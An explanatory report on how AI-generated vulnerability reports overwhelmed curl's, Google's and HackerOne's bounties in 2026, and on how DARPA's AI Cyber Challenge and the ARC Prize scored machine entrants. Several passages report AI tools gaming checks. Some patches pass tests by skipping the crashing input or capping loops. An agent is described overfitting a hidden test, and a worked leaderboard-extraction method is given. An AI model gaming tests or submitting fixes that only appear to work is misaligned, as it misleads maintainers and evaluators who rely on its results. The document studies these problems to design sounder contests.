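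In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues, according to *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. The maintainers confirmed only one as a vulnerability.

In July the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg judged the break a great success for the team, who went back to improving the software, but he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. If the flaws are real, a break only postpones the work. According to *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities so far that year and had at least 20 more waiting. In May the project had projected 55 for the whole year.

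In his slides for a talk on 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg writes that assessing an issue takes hours to days. Better reports take longer to assess, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. He also cites an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce it.

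The flood included one serious flaw, which a researcher at Anthropic found using the company's scanner. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file with curl. The team rated the flaw as high severity, a rating it had used only twice since 2021, and put out its next release two weeks early. That release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026.

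Within days the next wave arrived, at about ten new reports a day, according to the issue of 24 October. Even at only two hours each, assessing them would take 20 hours a day.

### Minor reports in the open

This wave led curl to change its rules again. Since 26 October it has asked researchers to post low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker and to send only high and critical ones privately through HackerOne. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg estimates that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity.

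Security teams usually keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix, so that attackers don't learn of it first. Stenberg accepted that reporting minor flaws in public would give attackers slightly longer to exploit them. In return, anyone could help judge the reports and fix the flaws. Researchers with AI tools were already searching each published fix for mistakes, and the new policy let them do so before the release. Someone might accidentally post a serious flaw in public, but Stenberg thought this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

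A maintainer first tags each public report as awaiting assessment, then replaces the tag with a verdict of none, low or medium. Anyone may comment, and a convincing objection can reopen the decision, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). In its disclosure policy, the curl project also asks people to describe a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

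Handling vulnerability reports in public would have been awkward while curl still paid bounties. Public reports are easy to copy, so the project would have had to establish who found each flaw first, and each report's tag would have determined someone's reward. Now that there are no rewards, the team can reclassify a supposed vulnerability as an ordinary bug by changing its tag.

More than 50 reports had arrived under the new policy by mid-November, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026. Only eight arrived the following week, and none of them was a vulnerability. In the issue of 21 November, Stenberg says the public reports gave newcomers problems to work on. More than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record for the project, but Stenberg was also spending more time reviewing what they sent. The project has so far gained helpers through the policy, but it has not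 yet had another week like the worst one in October.

### Anthropic's 45 findings

curl had asked for the largest batch of reports it received under the new policy. After Anthropic found the high-severity flaw, the project enrolled in the company's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in important open-source software. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 of them. Stenberg spread the findings over several days to soften the impact on the team, and published its verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

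| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards. Its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 described real faults, but Anthropic had presented every one as a vulnerability. The share of ordinary bugs was nearly double the 43% that curl had seen earlier in the year. This was partly because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats the most unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. A confirmed rate depends on the sponsor's threshold as well as on the quality of the reports, so the fall from 15–16% in April to 11% in this batch doesn't prove that the reports had got worse.

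Each finding came with code to reproduce the problem, and several included a proposed repair, but the maintainers usually had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven were still open on 18 November. They were mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into, and Stenberg was thinking of reconsidering curl's participation if later findings were as trivial. A second batch of 25, all of low severity, arrived in early December. The team put it off until after the release of 9 December, for which 19 vulnerabilities were already pending, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026.

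In September, AISLE sent curl 160 faults from its scans and described them as ordinary bugs. The maintainers agreed that most were genuine and fixed them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026. Maintainers have to handle a claimed vulnerability first because it might be dangerous, so submitters who reserve that label for faults an attacker could use save them much of the urgent work.

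### What ending the reward achieved

| Period | Reward offered | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Yes | About 2 a week | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | 3–4 a week | Below 5% |
| April 2026 | No | About 8 a week | 15–16% |
| Mid-October 2026 | No | About 10 a day | No figure |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | No | 45 at once | 11% |

The second and third rows alone don't show whether removing the money solved curl's problem, because curl changed its platform at the same time and better tools arrived within weeks. The drop in February could have come from the missing rewards or from reporters who had not yet found the new address. The improvement in quality from March onwards also appeared at many other projects. To isolate the effect of money, someone would have to compare curl with similar projects that kept paying through the spring of 2026.

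The available comparisons suggest that a reward is neither sufficient nor necessary to cause a flood. Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties in 2025 and saw no surge. An audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never paid for them. Money may still have made curl's flood worse. Stenberg noticed that reporters called every flaw critical, the level that could earn $10,000. Some of them presumably would not have reported anything without the chance of payment.

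The evidence is better on whether curl lost good reports by not paying. Stenberg had expected the most valued researchers to stay, and the number of real findings rose. If curl publishes all 19 pending vulnerabilities in December, it will have published about 88 in 2026, one more than the bounty produced in almost seven years. Researchers reported at least five of the 88 while the rewards still existed, and better tools are much of the reason for the others. Paying for this many vulnerabilities at the bounty's old average would have cost about $100,000.

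A less famous project shouldn't count on the same help. AI companies gain publicity from finding a flaw in software that runs almost everywhere, but they may have little reason to scan an obscure program for free. A bounty may still be the only way for such a project to get an expert to look for flaws.

### Why a filter could not stop the second flood

In 2025, a filter that passed only real vulnerabilities would have solved curl's problem, because the maintainers would have read fewer than ten reports a year. At the rate of April 2026, the same filter would have passed nearly 70 a year. A filter that passed only real faults would have removed just four of the 45 findings in Anthropic's batch.

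In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects calls to ignore all reports made with AI. He says the reports are now mostly accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because a machine found it doesn't make users safer. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI use would have excluded them all, including the report of the high-severity flaw.

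curl can't simply refuse the trivial ones either. Genuine vulnerabilities get a number in CVE, a public catalogue that companies use to keep track of flaws in their software. curl issues its own numbers, but if it declines to list a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else can list it. One reporter began such an appeal in February, when there was no longer any money at stake. The project can still turn down problems that would not hurt any user or existing application, and Stenberg intends to do so more often. AI systems keep finding strange combinations of curl's many options that nobody is likely to use, so this line will decide much of the future workload.

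When a report is true, the maintainers also have to fix the fault, find out which versions contain it and write a public explanation. After October's release, they issued updates for three older versions as well, which took 55 patches. Stenberg complained in *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 that very few reporters ever help with a fix.

curl's later measures therefore deal with when the work arrives and who does it. The team stopped assessing reports for a few days before its September and October releases, so that it could finish them in peace. It also cut to two the number of proposed code changes that any contributor may have open at once, whether or not they use AI. A bounty could set a similar limit on reports. This would hold down the load even when every submission is correct, provided that submitters could not get around it by opening more accounts.

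## Google and HackerOne: sponsors that demanded more proof or paused

curl's maintainers had little money and few people. Google has plenty of both, but its bounty for open-source software ran into much the same trouble. In March 2026 the company began to demand stronger evidence for some reports, in April it cut rewards, and on 1 October it closed the largest part of the programme to new reports.

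### Google raises its standard of proof

Google started the programme in 2022 to cover software it publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web toolkit Angular. Its rules separate two main kinds of flaw. A product vulnerability is a fault in the software itself, such as a bug that corrupts a program's memory when it opens a malicious file. A supply chain vulnerability lets an attacker tamper with the way Google builds or distributes the software, for example by using a leaked password to publish a fake version.

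Before the changes, Google paid $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in a flagship project and $101 to $3,133.70 for one in a standard project. It paid up to $31,337 for a supply chain flaw in a flagship project.

*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two problems with the AI-written reports that prompted the March rules. Some contained made-up steps for how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that do little harm or are in code that never runs.

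Google responded by requiring proof with reports of memory corruption in its top two tiers of projects. Researchers had to reproduce the fault in an existing test on OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged (Rudra, 2026, *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*). In April Google also stopped giving rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities in the two lower tiers.

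Google's March rule required higher-quality proof from all researchers, and those who had used AI could still earn a reward by supplying it. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported instead that the company would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, and Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) repeated the claim. But in the statement that CSO Online quotes, Google says only that "we will now require higher-quality proof".

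In its October announcement, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in every tier, whether a person or an automated tool had found them. It still accepts supply chain reports and processes anything that arrived before 1 October. Its separate Cloud programme may accept reports of flaws in some repositories if they affect a Cloud product.

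Google directed everyone else to its other bounties or to Patch Rewards, which pays for code improvements (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The company is redesigning the closed part and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but has not said when it will accept product reports again.

### What a crash or a merged patch proves

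OSS-Fuzz runs programs on huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the ones that make them crash, a technique called fuzzing. A short piece of code called a fuzz target passes each input to one part of the software. A researcher who finds an input that causes a crash can send it to Google, which can run the same target on it and see within minutes whether the program crashes.

A written argument takes much longer to check, because a reviewer has to follow the attack through the code and often has to set up a working copy of the software to try it. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who handle security reports about Google's browser, warns that AI-written reports are often nonsense and that the good ones bury the important facts in text. The software company Elastic, whose bounty used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, found that its analysts spent most of their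 time on reports they would eventually close. A reproduction rule would have immediately stopped the invented HTTP/3 attack reported to curl, because the function it was supposed to crash did not exist.

The rule specifies an existing fuzz target because researchers who write their own can call a function in a way that no real program would, and produce a crash that no attacker could cause. Existing targets are more reliable but still have faults. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 existing targets that led to 53 proposed corrections and exposed 14 false positives.

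Even when a crash is real, someone must decide, as at curl, whether an attacker could use it to do harm. They must also decide whether the flaw is new, because many different files can trigger the same mistake. Google normally pays once per root cause, so someone has to trace each crash back to the faulty code. Software can group crashes that happen in the same place, but a single mistake can also cause crashes in several places.

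When a patch has been merged, a maintainer who knows the code has read the change and decided to keep it. The sponsor can therefore check the submission quickly, but the maintainer has had to do a longer check. If the maintainer accepted the patch as a routine improvement, the merge is also weak evidence that the original fault was dangerous.

### Why the March rule did not prevent the pause

Google has not published the number of reports it received or what they were about, so the reasons are partly inferred. The most obvious is that the rule covered only memory corruption. Nothing crashes when a function fails to remove malicious code from a web page or the documentation recommends an insecure setting, so researchers could still argue for flaws like these in words. Go and Angular rely on languages that manage memory automatically, so for much of the software in the programme the new rule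 would rarely have applied.

The rule also changed which reports Google would accept, but people could still send the rest. If a person has to open a report to find that the proof is missing, the report has already taken some of the sponsor's time. An entry requirement saves that time only if it is enforced automatically. For example, the submission form could run the researcher's file and reject the report if nothing happens.

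Google could extend such a test well beyond crashes. For a flaw that lets an attacker read private files, it could hide a random code in a file on a test machine and accept only reports whose attack retrieves the code. For the web-page flaw, the attack would have to run a harmless command in a browser. A person would still have to read reports of bad advice in documentation, but would no longer have to sort through all the others to find them.

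### The Internet Bug Bounty and the cost of repair

The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund that used to pay curl's rewards, had an even stricter entry requirement than Google's. Researchers first reported a flaw to the affected project and could claim money only after the maintainers had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published a security notice crediting the finder. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project 20%.

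An invented vulnerability had almost no chance of earning money under these rules, but HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, still stopped taking new submissions on 27 March. AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million in over a decade, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

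The rules protected the fund's money by leaving all the checking to volunteers, whose earnings per report depended on how many reports were real. If a reward is $1,000, the project receives $200. When 15% of reports are real, the project assesses six or seven for each reward and earns about $30 per report. When only 5% are real, it assesses 20 and earns $10 per report, before anyone starts on the fix. Giving finders the other 80% made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill.

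HackerOne promised to review and pay for pending submissions "without disruption". Reports of later cuts to those payouts remain unconfirmed, and the version history of the fund's policy shows no such change.

The pause ended a bounty that Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had offered since 2016. The project has no budget of its own for rewards, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Its volunteers still accept and assess reports but no longer receive their 20% share.

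Node.js had already tried to reduce the load. After receiving more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, its team began requiring a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how well a researcher's earlier reports have turned out. On 19 February it also stopped newcomers without a score from reporting through the platform, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They now have to contact the team through a chat channel first. This keeps out throwaway accounts, but a newcomer who finds a serious vulnerability has to reach the right people and persuade them to listen.

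### HackerOne's figures for 2026

HackerOne has seen the same surge in submissions across a much larger set of programmes, most of them run by companies. In April it announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. About 25% described flaws that an attacker could exploit, a share that had stayed steady. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, volume was 130% higher than a year earlier.

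If only a quarter of reports hold up in ordinary conditions, most bounty submissions have always been invalid. The "vast majority" in Google's complaint may mean a much higher share of invalid reports, but the company has given no number. The increase in volume could have overwhelmed its reviewers even if that share had stayed the same.

HackerOne's annual totals don't fit easily with a steady 25% share of valid reports. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in rewards for the twelve months to June 2026. The previous year's edition, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, gave 84,900 valid reports and $81 million, so valid reports rose by only about 9%. If submissions ran 76% above the old level from February, when the surge began, through June, and the same share were valid, the annual total of valid reports should have risen by roughly 30%. Perhaps many reports were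 still waiting for a verdict, the two publications count differently, or the share of valid reports fell.

Since the summer, HackerOne has coped partly by letting AI agents close the clearest cases, such as spam and duplicates. Lee writes that the agents now process close to half of all reports and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. Volume is 2.3 times the previous year's, so people would still handle about 1.15 times as many reports as before, and those reports are harder. A researcher who comments on an automatic closure gets a human review. This is a sensible safeguard, but an AI system can trigger it by writing a comment as easily as it writes a report.

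HackerOne also began verifying the identity of anyone who submits to a bounty. This makes it harder to escape a ban or a low score by opening a new account, which people reporting bugs to curl could do.

Faster checking has not cleared the repair backlog. HackerOne's annual report found that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, while the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%.

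### Programmes that kept paying

GitHub kept its own bounty open and split it into two tiers. Since 27 July 2026, it has paid researchers with a proven record three to four times as much as everyone else (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity of flaw | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

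Researchers qualify for the higher rates once they have found one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without the required Signal score may submit up to four reports while they establish one.

The limit on reports probably reduces junk more than the lower public rates do. Suppose an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 5% chance of earning the $250 minimum. The submitter can expect $12.50 from it, so sending a thousand is still profitable. Someone limited to four has to choose the best ones. With identity checks, a hundred newcomers can send GitHub at most 400 reports before any of them has shown skill. GitHub can't control how many newcomers there are, though, and the rules are too recent to judge by their results.

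Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, changed its bounties in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) to favour original research over results that existing open-source tools or its own internal processes already produce. This makes sense because a sponsor that can run an AI scanner itself gains little by paying many outsiders to run the same one. Lee reports that people running the same scanners has increased duplicates in open-source programmes.

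Researchers can't see Mozilla's internal list, so they have to trust the company when it says it already knew about a flaw. A sponsor could remove this doubt by regularly publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, which reveals nothing about the flaws but lets the sponsor prove later that one was already there.

Google continued to pay bounties elsewhere. In its spring overhaul, it cut rewards for Chrome but raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). The Android programme now gives priority to kinds of flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding (SecurityWeek, *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*). Google will have to keep revising these priorities as the tools improve.

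### Paying for fixes

If fixing bugs is now scarcer than finding them, sponsors could pay for fixes instead. Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules* offer $100 to $15,000 for changes that make important open-source projects more secure. The author must persuade the maintainers to accept the patch, and can apply for the money only after it has stayed in the code for a month. Each person may submit at most three patches a month, and Google will not overrule maintainers who reject one.

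The programme mainly rewards changes that prevent a whole class of mistakes, such as moving risky code to a safer language, so it does not directly replace the bounty that Google closed. The panel decides case by case whether a patch for a single vulnerability qualifies, so a researcher whose report Google no longer accepts could write a good fix and still earn nothing.

Payment on acceptance has a clear advantage over payment for findings, because the sponsor receives something it can use and the month's wait gives other people time to notice if the patch breaks anything. But it protects the sponsor much better than the maintainers, because the limit of three a month applies to claims for money, which come after acceptance. Somebody could send 150 AI-written patches to different projects, get three accepted, and stay within Google's rules. If each patch took an hour to review, maintainers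 would have spent 50 hours for every patch they kept.

Google engineers Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that many projects have received AI-generated patches of "net-negative value" once they count review time. Their team now uses an AI agent to write fixes for crashes that OSS-Fuzz finds. Before a maintainer sees a patch, the system checks that it compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's existing tests. For now, a Google engineer also reads each patch, and the team sends no patches to projects that forbid AI-written code.

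A sponsor that pays outsiders for patches could impose the same checks, since a machine can run most of them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, scored patches automatically in its AI Cyber Challenge. But a patch can pass the tests by making the program skip the input that crashes it, which leaves the underlying mistake in place or disables a feature the tests don't cover. A maintainer still has to read the patches that pass, and a limit on how many each verified person may have under review, like curl's limit of two, would keep that work manageable.

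The sponsor should also give maintainers a fixed payment for time spent on review and repair, so that they earn the same whether they accept a report or reject it. The simplest reform of the Internet Bug Bounty would be to reverse its split and give projects 80% of each reward. But the fund relies on maintainers to decide which flaws are real, and they would then earn most of the money whenever they accepted a report. A project short of funds would be tempted to publish trivial bugs as vulnerabilities.

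## Contests built for AI entrants: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the ARC Prize

Google and HackerOne had to adapt rules they had written for human researchers. Two other sponsors expected machine entrants from the start and let programs do nearly all the judging. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which announced its winners in August 2025, paid for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The ARC Prize, which announced its latest results on 4 December 2026, pays for systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles. Both contests could score entries automatically because the organisers had prepared the problems and knew most of the answers.

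### How DARPA tested crashes and patches

Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge and seven reached the final. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in copies of real open-source projects, including curl. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that an AI model could not recall the answer from its training data. *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene.

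Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that made the software crash. The organisers' machines ran the input and rejected it if they could not reproduce the crash. A valid input earned up to 2 points.

A patch earned up to 6 points. The machines applied it to the code, compiled the result and checked that the software's normal functions still worked. After the deadline they ran the patched program on every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for the same flaw, and the patch had to stop all of them. A narrow patch might stop only the crash its author had seen. The entrants' inputs thus gave DARPA extra checking, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that teams had a reason to expose narrow patches, because an input that defeated a competitor's patch could lower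 that competitor's score.

Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a bug report was true. The organisers sent out 13 such reports, five of them false. Linking a crash, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw earned up to 7 more points, but a wrong link could lose as many. All submissions except these links lost value steadily over time, falling to half their original value at the last minute.

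### The penalty for wrong submissions

DARPA multiplied each team's points on a challenge by an accuracy multiplier,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were right. Crashes that the organisers could not reproduce counted as wrong, as did patches that fixed nothing and patches that duplicated the team's own earlier ones.

The penalty decided second place. In the slides for the results ceremony, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gives an overall r of 89.33% for the security company Trail of Bits and 44.44% for its competitor Theori. Putting these into the formula gives

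Trail of Bits: 1 − 0.1067⁴ ≈ 0.9999

Theori: 1 − 0.5556⁴ ≈ 0.905.

| | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that were right | 89.33% | 44.44% |
| Multiplier at that overall share | 0.9999 | 0.905 |
| Points before the penalty | 219.99 | 227.00 |
| Points actually lost | 0.64 | 16.32 |
| Final score | 219.35 | 210.68 |
| Prize | $3 million | $1.5 million |

Theori was ahead before the penalty, which dropped it to third place and cost it $1.5 million. It lost 7.2% of its points, rather than the 9.5% implied by the overall figure, because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately. Most of Theori's wrong submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges, so they could reduce only the points it had earned there.

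The fourth power makes the penalty lenient, so a team that is right half the time loses only 6% of its points. Suppose a system has made ten submissions on a challenge, nine of them right and worth 40 points in total before the penalty. It then sends ten speculative patches, one of which works and is worth 6 points. Its accuracy, r, falls from 90% to 50%, but its score rises from 40 to about 43. If DARPA had multiplied the points by r, the same ten patches would have cut the score from 36 to 23.

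A lenient penalty suited a research contest in which DARPA wanted teams to try risky techniques and machines handled most of the failures. It would suit a volunteer maintainer much less, since the gamble described above would mean reviewing ten patches to get one good one. The penalty becomes severe at very low accuracy, however. A submitter who was right 5% of the time, the rate among submissions to curl in 2025, would lose 81% of the reward.

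The multiplier also has no effect on an entrant who has earned nothing. This did little harm in a final with seven known teams that had spent two years preparing. In an open bounty, most people who send junk have no points to lose, so a penalty has to take something else from them, such as a deposit.

DARPA chose not to penalise duplicate crashes. In one extreme case, after the central part of team Lacrosse's system ran out of memory, the system produced almost nothing except more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. A machine can sort through these easily, but the same rule would not work for a bounty whose staff read every report.

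Even a scoring formula without obvious loopholes can reward the wrong behaviour. A competitor in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019). Sponsors can find such faults by scoring dummy entries before the contest opens, including one that does nothing and one that submits every guess it can produce.

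The AI Cyber Challenge tested its rules in advance. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had found the flaw itself, which put systems that were good at patching at a disadvantage. The organisers dropped this condition for the final and then held three unscored rounds so that they and the teams could find problems before any prize money was at stake.

### What the finalists achieved

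The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so even an answer key written by the sponsor needs checking.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the winners. Zhang and colleagues later analyzed the competition's database and counted 25 in ten projects. The systems patched 12 of the flaws in that count.

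Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million with 392.76 points, far ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so the ranking is a poor guide to technical skill. Three of the seven systems largely stopped earning points partway through. Two of them probably failed on the network tool Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. DARPA wanted software that people could use, so it was reasonable to reward reliability, but a sponsor looking for the best new method might have picked the wrong winner using the same scoring.

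The average cost per successful task was about $152, which DARPA contrasts with bug bounties that pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too flattering because the average probably includes many repeats. Carney's slides give total spending of $359,000, with every valid crash, patch, assessment or link counted as a success. At $152 each, that would be about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after leaving out duplicates. A sponsor would care more about the cost of each distinct flaw, which is about $5,000 if the total is divided by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws in DARPA's count. That figure includes the cost of seven teams searching the same code but excludes the prizes, the development of the systems and the work of planting the flaws.

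### Patches that pass every test

The automatic tests did not catch every bad patch. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI repair tools and had experts read the patches that passed all the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from the coding agent Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler tool. Some patches stopped an endless loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions, without correcting the cause. Another stopped an attack that used links inside an archive, but it rewrote the links when it should only have checked them.

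The tools ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. The difference in cost between generating patches and checking them is likely to last longer. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 to generate, and checking them took a person-week.

DARPA's contest also needed experts. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one of Team Atlanta's repair tools, mentions that the organisers manually reviewed the submitted patches after the contest ended. The organisers had announced this review in the rules, which gave examples of unacceptable fixes, such as fixing a bug in how a program frees memory by never freeing any. The seven teams submitted 202 patches that counted towards their accuracy, few enough for people to read. An open contest with thousands of entrants would need to limit human review to the patches in line for a prize.

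### The ARC Prize and its hidden puzzles

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of general reasoning tests. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve all of these puzzles without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report on the previous contest. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

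Entrants practise on public puzzles and then upload a program to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, which runs it on puzzles that entrants never see. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a paper on their own entry, Case and Danger report that ARC-AGI-2 has 240 hidden puzzles. One set produces the scores that entrants see during the contest, and a separate private set decides the prizes.

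The programs run without internet access, so they cannot send the hidden puzzles to their developers or ask a commercial AI model for help. They also have to fit on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had twelve hours on four graphics processors for ARC-AGI-2 and nine hours on a single, larger one for ARC-AGI-3. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to fit.

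Entrants who want prize money must publish their code first. ARC Prize describes this openness as a condition of competing officially, because the contest exists to spread methods. Publishing the code also makes cheating riskier. Anyone can rerun a winning program on new puzzles or search its code for stored answers, and a sponsor who pays only after publication can still withhold the money.

In 2026 the contest grew several times larger, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

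| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 91.25% |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet released | 72.56% |
| Papers submitted | 90 | 708 |

Yi-Chia Chen had the top ARC-AGI-2 score and received about $450,000 in all, including an award for a paper. Four teams passed the 85% threshold and shared a $150,000 bonus. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. There were more than six times as many entries as in 2025, partly because there were now two contests. The extra entries took more computer time but didn't give anyone more to read, unlike the surges in submissions at curl and Google.

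The offline rule means the prize does not measure the best AI available. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which could not enter because it runs on the company's servers, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. A sponsor who offers a prize for reaching a certain score therefore has to specify the test setup as precisely as the score, or an entrant can dispute the result.

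### Why repeated attempts wear out a hidden test

Each score that an entrant sees gives away a little information about the hidden answers. Take a test with n yes/no questions, and an entrant who answers them all at random. The expected score is one half, and scores typically vary around it by 1/(2√n), which is 2.5 percentage points for 400 questions. Among k random entries, the best will be roughly √(2 ln k) times that far above the average, so the best score is about

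1/2 + √(ln k / 2n).

With 10,000 random entries on 400 questions, this comes to about 61%. The winning entry is still made of random guesses, so it would score about 50% on a new set of questions.

An entrant who uses the scores can do much better with far fewer attempts. Suppose the entrant submits random answers, reverses every set that scores below half, and then takes a majority vote on each question. Each set alone is right only about 52% of the time, but the small advantages add up. After 100 entries the combined answers would score about 66% on the same 400 questions, and after 400 entries about 79%, without any knowledge of the subject. An AI agent that keeps changing its program and retains whatever raises the score is also fitting the program to the hidden answers, even if nobody planned an attack.

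Luck can affect who crosses a threshold on ARC-AGI-2, even though guessing would not work because each answer is a whole grid. If 120 of the 240 hidden puzzles decide the prizes, a system that would solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run has about a 23% chance of reaching 85%. With thousands of teams, several could pass by luck. A larger test would reduce the problem, as would a second test for all teams near the threshold.

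Organisers usually round the scores they show entrants and limit how often entrants may resubmit. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call such measures poorly understood heuristics and propose a method with a mathematical guarantee. Their method shows an entrant a new score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and an entrant's best score so far is 70%. An entry that scores 72% still shows as 70%, while one that scores 74% shows as 74%. The random entries in the majority-vote attack would nearly all return the same number, so the entrant could not tell which ones to reverse. Starting from 50%, the displayed score can change at most 16 times before it reaches 100%, however many entries the entrant submits. The drawback is that honest entrants can't see small improvements either.

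An entrant with many accounts can get around part of this protection, since each account has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the error the organiser will tolerate. If an entrant had 100 accounts, the organiser would need about 100 times as many questions for the same accuracy. Halving the error takes eight times as many. Verifying identities, as HackerOne now does, is much cheaper than writing the extra questions.

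The surest protection is a separate set of questions that does not affect the scores entrants see during the contest, which the ARC Prize uses. But this set also loses value once a sponsor reuses it for later rounds, and DARPA's planted flaws became useless for another contest when the organisers released them. Sponsors therefore have to keep writing new problems. The ARC Prize is already developing a fourth version of its test for early 2027, because entrants have nearly exhausted the second.

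### Keeping entrants away from the scoring

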